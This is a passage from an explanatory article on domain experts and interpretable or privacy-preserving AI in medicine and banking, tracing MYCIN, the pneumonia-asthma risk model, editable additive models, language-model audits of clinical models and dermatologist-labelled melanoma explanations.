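# Expert shortages and explainable, privacy-preserving AI in healthcare and finance

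## What domain experts contribute and where they are scarce

Hospitals use machine-learning systems to read scans and flag patients whose condition may worsen, and banks use them to score loan applications and stop fraudulent payments. Patients, borrowers and regulators want explanations as well as correct answers, the law restricts the use of personal records, and someone competent has to check the systems before and after they go into use. This work takes people who know medicine or banking, and developers often complain that such people are hard to get. The complaint can refer to several different problems, and solving one may not solve another.

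Domain knowledge is what practitioners know about their field, written or unwritten, that the data alone do not show. A pharmacist knows that the antibiotic tetracycline discolours young children's teeth; a table of past prescriptions would show that children rarely get the drug, but not why. A loan officer knows that a garden centre runs short of cash every February and recovers by May, so a low winter balance is not a sign of trouble. Domain experts are the people who hold this knowledge, such as dermatologists and fraud analysts, as distinct from AI specialists.

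Explainable AI means methods that let people see why a model gave an output. *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* (Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues, 2017) divides these methods by when the explanation arises. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly. Examples include a short decision tree for chest pain and a bank's scorecard that adds points for steady employment and subtracts points for missed payments, which a loan officer can total by hand. A post-hoc explanation comes afterwards, for a model that nobody can read, such as a neural network with millions of internal weights.

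LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) is a common post-hoc method that explains one case at a time. It restates the case in terms a person can follow, such as a list of the words in a medical note. It then makes many slightly altered copies, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a simple model, often a weighted sum, to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The simple model's weights are the explanation. For a blocked card payment, they might show that the amount and the country pushed the score over the limit. The analyst is therefore reading a description of the simple model, which only has to match the opaque model for cases similar to that payment.

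Holzinger and colleagues see a tension between accuracy and clarity because the best-performing methods are often the least transparent. But they also cite readable additive models that matched the best opaque ones on large hospital datasets. Definitions of key terms also vary. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), uses "interpretability" for how well people understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for how well stakeholders, including lay people, understand its results.

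Privacy-preserving AI covers ways of training or running a model while limiting what anyone can learn about the people in the data. A hospital may de-identify clinical notes by removing names and dates before a researcher sees them. With federated learning, institutions train a shared model by exchanging model updates while each keeps its own data. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a result. In banking, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes Project Aurora, which combines AI with privacy technology so that analysts can look for money laundering across borders. The innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, runs the project.

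### MYCIN and the bottleneck

The idea that experts are the scarce resource in AI is nearly fifty years old and comes from medicine. In 1972, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University began work on MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis and recommended drugs. Its rules came from physicians rather than from patient files, and each had a number for how far the physicians trusted it. Under one rule, if bacteria grown from a patient's blood are rod-shaped and gram-negative (a result of a staining test), and the patient's defences are weak, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that they are *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. To identify the cause of an infection, the program worked backwards through the relevant rules and prompted the physician for any missing facts. In a preliminary evaluation by a panel of experts, most of the judges rated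 its decisions the same as, or as good as, their own in 90% of the cases.

Edward Feigenbaum, whose group at Stanford built MYCIN and several similar programs, argued in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's power came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from its method of inference. He wrote that "the acquisition of domain knowledge was the bottleneck problem", which others later turned into the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Much of this knowledge was good guesses and good practice that no textbook recorded, and specialists were unable, rather than unwilling, to share it because, in Feigenbaum's words, the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing".

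PUFF was a program for interpreting lung-function tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Engineers derived 55 rules from one lung physiologist, using 100 chosen cases, and then compared the program's diagnoses with an expert's on 150 new cases. Agreement ranged from about 90% to 100%, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity ratings had to match. The comparison measured how well the program copied an expert, not whether its diagnoses were correct. The work took under 50 hours of the expert's time and under 20 person-weeks of the engineers'. At 40 hours a week, the engineers may have spent something like 16 hours for every hour the physiologist gave. For a narrow task with a willing expert, the scarcer person may have been the engineer who could turn conversation into rules.

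The group also tried to obtain rules without interviewing experts. Another of its programs, META-DENDRAL, used recorded measurements to infer rules about how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts fragments by mass. In some tests it recreated rules that the group had earlier obtained from chemists. For one family of ringed molecules, whose theory chemists had not fully worked out, it produced new rules that experts judged excellent. Modern machine learning works in roughly the same way, with models learning from data and experts judging the results instead of supplying the rules.

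An attempt to teach with MYCIN revealed what the interviews had missed. Its builders wanted it to give explanations because, according to *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. A physician could therefore type WHY in reply to any question. In one consultation, the program asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The first WHY produced a rule that used the answer to determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The second produced a rule that used immunosuppression to determine whether the patient had received steroids. The third produced a rule connecting steroids with the bacteria behind the meningitis, but none of the three rules explained the underlying physiology.

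William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, tried to reuse MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, uses as its central example a rule against giving tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug binds in growing bone and blackens the permanent teeth, which is undesirable in a child. MYCIN's rule contained only the age and the prohibition, because nobody had written in the steps between them. The rules also never stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. A student who wondered why the program considered one hypothesis before another would often have found no medical reason, since the program tried rules in the order in which the team had typed them in.

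When Clancey's team pressed physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had plainly not been using them. Carelessness therefore does not explain the gap. Clancey's explanation is that the middle steps of the reasoning stay the same from patient to patient, so with practice physicians stop going through them. The team restored some of these steps in a further program, which restated the data in MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis as stages in the usual course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the first symptoms. This took separate work by people who understood both the medicine and the program, and asking the original experts for more rules would not have produced it.

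In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) came to doubt the idea behind the bottleneck, that knowledge is stored in experts' heads and has to be transferred to the machine. He concluded that the engineers and physicians had been building new medical models together. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate. He also stopped treating a rule's justification as proof that the rule was correct, and came to see it as a design rationale, a record of why people had chosen this version and what had been wrong with the one before. If he is right, a single round of interviews is not enough, even with a willing expert, because the model and the practice around it both keep changing.

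### Where experts enter a system today

Machine learning has spread the expert's role over the whole life of a system, starting before training, when someone has to define the problem. A bank, for example, has to decide whether a loan has gone bad after one missed payment or after three. Even MYCIN's confidence numbers involved an unstated choice of this kind. According to Clancey, they combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider when choosing treatment. These are different targets and would need different training data today.

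Experts also supply labels, the answers attached to the examples. Holzinger and colleagues note that labelling ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million everyday pictures, took more than a year of human labour on Amazon's crowd-work site. Most people can label a picture of a dog, but fine-grained medical categories need skilled annotators, and the researchers warn that labelling for such tasks may be unattainable at large scale.

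Experts also help to choose the features, or inputs, that a model uses. PUFF's rules compared a patient's lung volumes with the values predicted for that patient, as a lung specialist does, rather than using raw volumes alone. Neural networks that take in whole images depend less on hand-made features, and reducing that dependence is one of the aims that Holzinger and colleagues set for the field. Experts can then focus on what the data leave out. Arisha Salman and Camila Quevedo-Vega of CGAP, an organisation that works on financial inclusion, argue in the Cambridge report that informal workers and very small businesses leave few or no records, so lenders' data do not reflect how these customers live. A specialist in such lending would know to look for this gap, while a developer with only the dataset would have no reason to.

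Explanations are hard to judge because they can be satisfying without being true. Clancey gives the example of medical students who learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Biologists had already discredited this story, but it helped the students because it connected with something familiar. A post-hoc explanation of a neural network can also be appealing but wrong, and it takes someone who knows the field to notice. Experts are an imperfect standard too, since Holzinger and colleagues point out that they are sometimes unable or unwilling to explain their own decisions.

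Assessing privacy risk requires two kinds of expert. A privacy statistician can estimate how many people share a combination of age, postcode and diagnosis, while a clinician may recognise that a rare operation in a small town identifies the patient even without a name. But removing every identifying detail can remove what made the record useful. Eric Duflos of CGAP, also writing in the Cambridge report, notes that AI can do much to protect consumers from fraud but often increases the risks to their personal data. Deciding how much privacy risk to accept for better fraud protection requires experts in both fraud and data protection.

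Finally, experts review systems in use. Feigenbaum describes an early example, TEIRESIAS, a companion program to MYCIN. When an expert disagreed with a diagnosis, the program led the expert back through the chain of rules to the faulty step, took in a corrected or new rule, and reran the consultation. Experts cannot edit a neural network rule by rule, but they still need to review its decisions. Holzinger and colleagues insist that clinicians whom a system supports, and sometimes overrules, must be able to retrace its decision on demand. Some reviewers also have to come from outside the team that built the system, because bank supervisors expect people other than the developers to validate important models, and in the European Union notified bodies assess many medical devices before sale.

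### Four kinds of shortage

A reported shortage of experts may be any of four problems. There may be too few qualified people anywhere, in which case only training more of them or finding a substitute will help. There may be enough experts, but they are busy running clinics or clearing alerts, so the question is who will pay for their time. They may be available and willing but not allowed to see the data, and hiring more of them won't change that. Or there may be plenty of experts in the field and plenty of engineers on the AI teams, but hardly anyone competent in both areas.

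*Learning Linear Causal Models*, which traces the "knowledge bottleneck" to Feigenbaum's 1977 paper, notes that many tasks have no human experts to interview because people have never had occasion to do them. Medicine and banking seldom lack experts entirely, but whether they have enough depends on the task. A city can have enough dermatologists for its clinics and far too few to label a million photographs, which is the situation Holzinger and colleagues have in mind. Assessing a shortage therefore requires estimating the hours of expert judgement a project needs as well as counting licensed specialists.

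For finance, recent evidence comes from a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 628 organisations, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Respondents were 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. The results need careful interpretation because participation was voluntary and the answers are self-assessments. Smaller firms are also over-represented, and organisations keen on AI were probably more likely to reply.

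The regulators' answers come closest to showing a shortage of staff. When asked what limits their monitoring of AI, 75% of authorities in emerging and developing economies and 57% in advanced economies named limited internal expertise or resources. Because this answer combines expertise with resources, it doesn't show whether an authority can't find experts or can't afford to hire them.

PUFF took fifty hours of expert time, which is little for a working program but more than a full week out of one specialist's practice, for a system with only 55 rules. The Cambridge survey offers a rough modern comparison. Of the 145 vendors who answered a question about obstacles in their clients' data, 19% named the cost and effort of preparing and labelling it. That low figure is not a safe guide to hospitals. A bank gets many of its labels without expert work, when a borrower stops paying or a customer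 disputes a charge, whereas someone qualified has to read a biopsy.

Restrictions on access ranked well above labelling. Among the same vendors, 41% cited limits on data sharing, including privacy laws and rules that keep data within a country, 30% cited difficulty getting labelled or high-risk datasets, and 46% cited old systems and data held in separate departments that don't share it. Better privacy technology would not remove that last obstacle, which has little to do with the law. These questions were about data, not people, so they show the barrier only indirectly. Still, a fraud analyst at one bank, however expert, cannot normally see another bank's transactions, and Project Aurora addresses that difficulty.

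The survey's clearest evidence concerns people who combine financial and technical skills. Half of the financial firms used explainability methods, and the rest did not or were unsure. Vendors rated 52% of their clients as having little or no expertise with such tools and only 7% as having a lot. The Cambridge researchers add that existing techniques demand technical skill that financial experts may not be able to acquire, so the people best placed to judge whether an explanation makes sense may be unable to produce or read it. Supervisors know banking, but 62% of authorities in poorer economies and 41% in richer ones reported too little technical expertise in AI. In one response, Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements is working with the Hong Kong and British regulators on a prototype that would let supervisors test banks' models themselves.

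The survey's best-known finding on skills, that talent is a main barrier to AI, is weaker evidence of a shortage of domain experts than it looks. The executive summary and Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) both list "talent", but the label in the questionnaire results is "AI/ML talent" (ML is machine learning), which 41% of firms and 47% of regulators chose. A bank that cannot recruit machine-learning engineers may have all the credit specialists it needs. Lack of banking knowledge is not among the six leading barriers for any group, but the respondents were mostly senior managers, technology leads and officials, who feel a lack of engineers more directly than a fraud team's need for another analyst. Access to expertise was a main benefit of AI for 36% of firms, while only 6% of vendors presented it as one. The Cambridge researchers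 read this as demand for AI specialists, but it would fit equally well with firms hoping that the software will supply the judgement of an experienced underwriter.

Domain knowledge appears in the survey under risks. The Cambridge researchers call it "collective forgetting" when an organisation automates a process and its staff lose the memory and skill to do it by hand, a loss that may only become apparent in a crisis. Collective forgetting and the loss of human oversight, taken together, worried 55% of firms, including 60% of the traditional institutions among them, and 42% of regulators. These firms fear that using AI will leave them with fewer people who still know how the work is done, but they are not reporting a shortage of experts now.

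## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project involving several US institutions tested machine learning as a way to predict pneumonia patients' risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Pneumonia killed about one in ten of the hospital patients in the project's records. For low-risk patients, home treatment is both cheaper and safer than a hospital stay. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on the project. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explained why the project's most accurate model was never used on patients.

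The pneumonia model was a neural network. On one set of records it had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which predicts risk from a weighted sum of the patient's features. AUC is the chance that a model gives a patient who died a higher risk than a patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team was also testing a program that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without.

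The rule contradicted medical knowledge, but it described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, the rule gave a conclusion without the reason for it. The 46 features that Caruana and colleagues list for one of the datasets include asthma, wheezing and admission through the emergency room, but not intensive care. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the computer scientists learned the likely cause of the pattern by talking to physicians. A hospital that used such a model to choose whom to send home would have sent asthma patients home because intensive care had saved earlier ones.

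If the rule learner had picked up this pattern, the neural network almost certainly had too. The team knew several ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but had no way to find other patterns like it. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment for pneumonia, and nobody could have seen whether the network rated them as low risk. So the team chose logistic regression and accepted its lower accuracy. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that a researcher could set to zero or make positive. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) criticises later writers who blamed the error on the subtle patterns that machine learning picks up, when a model as simple as logistic regression had made the same error.

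### A model made of curves

By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a type of model that gave up much less accuracy in return for being readable. A generalized additive model (GAM) has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. Their version also includes a few pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *p* is the patient's probability of death. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve showing how much one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the log-odds. Each *f<sub>ij</sub>* does the same for a pair of features and is drawn as a coloured map. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line.

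Training first fits the single-feature curves using many small decision trees, then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that would help. The pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which together with the 46 curves makes 56 graphs. Microsoft researchers later packaged the method as the explainable boosting machine.

The data covered 14,199 adults, of whom 1,542 died. They were inpatients at 78 US hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988, according to Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, who used the same records in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023). Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, random forests 0.846, boosted trees 0.849, the model with curves alone 0.854 and the model with curves and pairs 0.858. They did not include neural networks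 in the comparison. In the 1990s, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so they would probably have matched the readable model or slightly beaten it.

Physicians had earlier divided continuous features into clinically meaningful ranges, including ten for age, because logistic regression could not fit curves. Training the new model on these ranges instead of the raw numbers lowered its AUC by about 0.01. At least for age, the raw data gave a more accurate curve than the physicians' ranges did.

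### Correcting the asthma term

The new model learned the asthma pattern again. The published graph of this pattern has no number, so the example below uses invented figures for asthma and breathing rate. The constant and the age score come from Caruana and colleagues.

An 82-year-old woman arrives with pneumonia. The model's constant is −2.2, which on its own corresponds to a risk of death of about 10%. Her age adds 0.2, her fast breathing adds 0.4, and her asthma subtracts 0.3. Everything else about her is average and adds nothing. Her total is −1.9, which the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^1.9) converts to a 13% risk of death. If the hospital admits anyone at 15% or above, she falls below the threshold.

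| Asthma term | Total log-odds | Predicted risk of death | Decision at a 15% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −1.9 | 13.0% | Treat at home |
| 0, term removed | −1.6 | 16.8% | Admit |
| +0.3, redrawn by an expert | −1.3 | 21.4% | Admit |

An editor can make this change without retraining the model. Training centres every curve so that it averages zero over the patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. But neither zero nor +0.3 is a measured value, because measuring the correct one would require data on asthma patients with pneumonia whom doctors had treated at home, and these records contain only inpatients. The edit also leaves related curves unchanged, including the one for wheezing, so a wheezing asthma patient's score may still include some of the effect that the editor meant to remove.

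### Other suspect patterns

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and wanted someone to investigate before editing the model's terms.

Other curves reflected how staff recorded data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently considered any rate in that range normal and entered zero. A zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, was associated with lower risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for patients who looked well.

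The risk the model assigned to age jumped at 67 and again at 86, and fell after 100. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement and the accompanying change in insurance. The jump at 86 might reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the training sample. Caruana and colleagues suggested retraining on other samples to check.

Anyone could see all of this in the graphs, but interpreting them took several kinds of knowledge. A layperson might find the asthma curve strange, but explaining it required knowing where hospitals sent asthma patients. Explaining the heart-rate curve required knowing how staff filled in the forms. The asthma term accurately forecast deaths among patients receiving the usual care, so seeing the danger also required knowing that the hospital would use the score to decide whom to send home.

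Reading every graph also takes time. In a second study, on patients who return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues concede that experts cannot examine that many carefully, so they showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. This makes a single prediction readable, but a harmful term can go unseen until it affects someone. The method also depends on named features that physicians recognise. Photographs don't have these, so researchers working with images have tried explanations built from clinical concepts.

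### Experts redraw the curves

In slides from a talk, Caruana (2017) insisted that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients. At first, editing meant writing code. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays a model's curves and lets a physician drag, flatten or smooth them. Side panels show how each edit changes the model's accuracy and which patients it affects, and a history lets others undo it.

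A physician and three researchers used the tool on the pneumonia model over a video call. They set the asthma term to zero and smoothed the jump in risk at age 86. They also flattened the fall in risk after age 100. They accepted that this fall might be real, since people who live that long may be unusually robust, but the physicians did not want to deny care to very old people on such weak evidence. In the sample they had loaded, the flattening affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms.

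Wang and colleagues also describe a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician levelled this dip and several smaller ones at higher temperatures, commenting that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer". The physician kept an odd plateau in the curve for breathing rate, though, because children with bronchiolitis or asthma often breathe fast without having sepsis. A researcher editing the curves without a physician might well have removed that plateau. The team planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital, and the paper reports no results from patients.

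Wang and colleagues then gave the tool to seven data scientists with a model of loan repayment. The model rated applicants with almost no debt as slightly less likely to repay than applicants with moderate debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people with almost no debt have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because other features would account for inexperience and the other because applicants should not be penalized for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable changing it without asking finance experts. The two removals were policy choices, which the tool cannot distinguish from corrections of errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its safeguards do not stop an editor from adding bias or manipulating predictions.

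Engineers make similar edits outside medicine. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes reshaping a model's curves for features whose physics is well understood. The model predicts how far ground slides sideways in an earthquake.

### Predicting under the usual care

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the interpretable model with making the asthma error easier to see and therefore to fix. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* regards the fix as a mistake, because the model predicts what happens to patients under the usual hospital care, whereas its users want to know what would happen if they sent a patient home. On this view, the asthma pattern was a warning that the researchers had asked the model to predict the wrong thing, and they responded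 by patching the terms that looked odd.

*The risks of risk assessment* (2024) points out that a model trained without regard to treatment estimates risk "under current care" and gives no estimate for patients who get less. This objection is strong here because the training data contain no patients treated at home. Every curve in the model reflects both how ill the patients were and how well the hospital treated them. An expert notices the effect of treatment only where it was strong enough to reverse a curve's expected slope. If good care had halved the apparent danger of some condition, its curve would still slope the expected way and nobody would think to edit it.

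Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, not causes, and note that randomising patients' care to get better data would usually be unethical. Without such data, editing the model by hand is a stopgap. It is better than using the model unedited, but it gives no reason to trust the curves that look right.

### Language models as readers

Language models have been trained on a great deal of medical text, so they might save physicians some of the work of reading a model's curves. Lengerich and colleagues turned each pneumonia curve into a list of intervals and values, gave the lists one at a time to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and asked for anything surprising. GPT-4 flagged a fall in predicted risk at very high levels of creatinine, which usually signal failing kidneys, and suggested that these patients might receive more aggressive care, the same explanation given for the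 asthma patients. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) reports that a clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful, though this is one clinician's opinion of one answer.

Bordt and colleagues also measured simpler skills. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly from such curves and found the largest jump in 27 of 31. When they swapped the male and female values in a model of survival on the *Titanic*, GPT-4 described the altered curve and noted that the result was counterintuitive, so it was not simply repeating the historical record.

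The two lists of surprises that Lengerich and colleagues published for the pneumonia model are less reassuring. Neither includes asthma, chronic lung disease or chest pain. Both include the fall in risk as blood pressure rises, which GPT-4 called surprising because high blood pressure is unhealthy. But very low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients, as the researchers note in a footnote. An earlier model, GPT-3.5, produced five plausible surprises about pneumonia patients without being given any curves.

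Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 answered 57.2%, which the paper mistakenly calls correct. GPT-4 had converted the age score of 0.29 into a probability without adding the constant. Adding it gives a risk of roughly 13% for an otherwise average patient of that age. A clinician who knew that about one in ten of these patients died would probably have questioned 57%.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026), two researchers in Tianjin, trained models on records from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws reversed the effect of an established risk factor, as the pneumonia data had done with asthma. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, could submit data for invented patients but saw only the predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those.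 All three failures involved the smallest reversal.

It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because they described steps that were in the model but very small. The program could not find what 15% of the reports described in the model at all. Explainable boosting machines, the closest relatives of the pneumonia model, drew the most reports, at 22.5 per run. Sorting the reports would take up the expert time that the method is supposed to save, although a program can do the first pass. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships from the unflawed models, but only 11% held up in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of features.

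Liu and Yang also wrote a script to detect the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which kinds they had planted, and they gave the script a list of ten stroke risk factors whose direction of effect is well established, so it relied on medical knowledge that other people had already collected. GPT-6 Astra got no such list, but its instructions named the kinds of problem to look for, including effects that contradict medical knowledge.

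Their companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), comes closer to how the asthma error arose. Liu and Yang trained a network on simulated patients whose records left out many deaths among older women farmers, as can happen when families take dying relatives home. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra picked out this group in all six runs. By querying the model, a machine can find a group whose risk looks too low. But the model cannot show whether the group really is at lower risk, because that depends on what happened to the missing patients. Confirming that a model is sound is also difficult. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) found that a language model named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed radiotherapy networks but cleared only two of five sound ones without being forced to.

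None of this shows how well a language model would have handled the asthma curve in 1995. The story is now so widely told that any current model was probably trained on it.

### Missed errors and lost effects

An expert can also remove a true pattern from a model. Caruana and colleagues state that asthma patients with pneumonia run a much higher risk outside hospital, but they give no figure for it and don't report how many went to intensive care. Part of the low risk may have had causes other than intensive care. In Terraneo and Centanni (2014), *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, the 139 asthma patients among 4,079 people with pneumonia were on average nine years younger than the rest and less severely ill on admission. The pneumonia model accounts for age and many signs of severity, though the zeros in its records make some of them less clear.

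"Asthma" may also cover groups with opposite risks. In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, severe sepsis patients with stable asthma had about 43% lower odds of dying in intensive care than those without asthma. Patients having an acute attack had about four times the odds of those without asthma, although that estimate is very imprecise. If pneumonia behaves similarly, setting a single asthma term to zero discards a real effect for one group and understates the danger for the other. Treatment may have differed between these groups, so the comparison has some of the same weakness as the pneumonia records.

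The edit is still easy to defend for admission decisions, since an unnecessary night in hospital does less harm than a death at home. The unedited term might be better for another purpose, such as checking whether a hospital's death rate is higher than expected given its patients' conditions.

Experts can judge only the curves they are shown, and those curves depend on how the model was fitted. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) examined intensive-care records in which missing values for a measure of lung function had been replaced by the average, 332. Curves built from decision trees showed a sudden anomaly at that value, but two smoother methods hid it. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) sampled 10,000 models that fitted data from the same source about equally well. Near 330, the curve for that measure jumped downward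 in 7,012 of them and upward in some of the others. A physician shown only one of these models could give a reasonable explanation for a jump that goes the opposite way in another.

The asthma rule is well known because someone caught it, so it doesn't show how often experts catch such patterns. The 1990s team had readable rules, physicians to consult, and good reason to look for more dangerous patterns after finding one. They still did not recognise similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which Caruana found only when he went back to the records about twenty years later. When Wang and colleagues edited the same model with a physician in 2022, they described changes to the terms for age and asthma, but none to those for chronic lung disease or chest pain.

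## Explaining melanoma diagnoses in dermatologists' terms

Melanoma causes most deaths from skin cancer, and early on it is hard to tell from an ordinary mole (a nevus). Dermatologists examine a suspicious spot through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier, and describe it in terms such as "grey patterns" or "black dots at the edge". A neural network trained on dermoscope photographs receives only pixels, rather than named medical inputs like those of the pneumonia model.

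Most researchers have dealt with this by drawing heatmaps. Grad-CAM, a very common method, estimates how strongly each region of an image contributed to the network's diagnosis and colours the regions accordingly. If the heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who sees a sign of melanoma there may assume that the network responded to the same sign, but it may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in that corner. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this problem the "interpretability gap".

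Heatmaps are popular partly because they need no experts. In a 2022 review by some of the same researchers, 27 of 29 studies of explainable skin cancer recognition used post-hoc methods. Chanda and colleagues suspect that interpretable models were rare because experts have to annotate the training images with concepts that people understand, whereas heatmap code is available in software libraries. For their own model, they had experts annotate the images.

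### Turning a vocabulary into labels

The team, at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, compiled a fixed list of features that dermatologists already used. They revised it after feedback from a pilot study and from the dermatologists doing the labelling, and a panel of board-certified dermatologists approved it. The list has ten features of melanoma and eight of nevi. Some count only on one part of the body, such as pigment invading the openings of hair follicles, which counts on the face. Most of the nevus features, such as a single pattern in a single colour, imply that no melanoma feature is present. The exception is "melanoma simulator", which describes a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma.

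The photographs came from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. The team used 3,611 images of 1,981 melanomas and nevi, all with a biopsy result. The diagnoses therefore required no new expert time. Nobody had labelled the features, so 14 dermatologists ticked the ones they saw and outlined each on the image. One labelled all 3,611 images and the other 13 labelled 200 to 300 lesions each, so every lesion had labels from at least two people. When the labels differed, the team kept every feature that anyone had ticked.

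The team told the dermatologists the biopsy results so that a wrong diagnosis would not waste an image. The labels therefore record how experts justify a known answer. A dermatologist who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may find grey patterns in it that she would have overlooked in the clinic.

The team then trained a standard image network, ResNet50, to predict the features instead of the diagnosis. A fixed rule supplies the diagnosis: if the network detects at least two melanoma features, the system reports melanoma. Dermatologists use a similar rule by hand, the seven-point checklist. To make the network look in the right place, the team added a second penalty during training:

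$$L = L_C + 10\,L_A, \qquad L_A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{2A_{i,c}H_{i,c}}{A_{i,c}+H_{i,c}}\right)$$

Here *L<sub>C</sub>* is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong features, *N* is the number of images and *C* the number of features. For image *i* and feature *c*, *A* is the network's Grad-CAM heatmap and *H* is the region the dermatologists outlined. The fraction measures their overlap, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. If the heatmap and the outline each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the fraction is (2 × 50)/(100 + 100) = 0.5. Training therefore pushed the network to base a prediction of "grey patterns" on the part of the mole where a dermatologist had seen them.

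On the test images, the system had a balanced accuracy of 81%, against 80% for the same kind of network trained without the dermatologists' labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that a system classifies correctly. With about 200 test images, a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful, so the explainable system was about as accurate as the other. The networks differed more in which parts of the image they relied on. The average heat inside the lesion was 36 times that outside it for the system trained with the labels, and 4 times for the other. Rulers and ink marks nearly always lie outside the lesion, so this is good evidence that the dermatologists' outlines helped.

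Feedback from the two dermatologists the team consulted also changed how the system displays its reasons. They disliked the usual rainbow heatmap because it covered the lesion and they had to keep switching back to the plain photograph. The final version draws a thin outline around the most influential region, names the feature, and notes whether the evidence for it is strong.

### Surer, but not clearly more accurate

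Between July and December 2022, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, completed a three-round test. Each judged the same 15 images in every round, one of them a repeat, with at least two weeks between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and explanation in the third.

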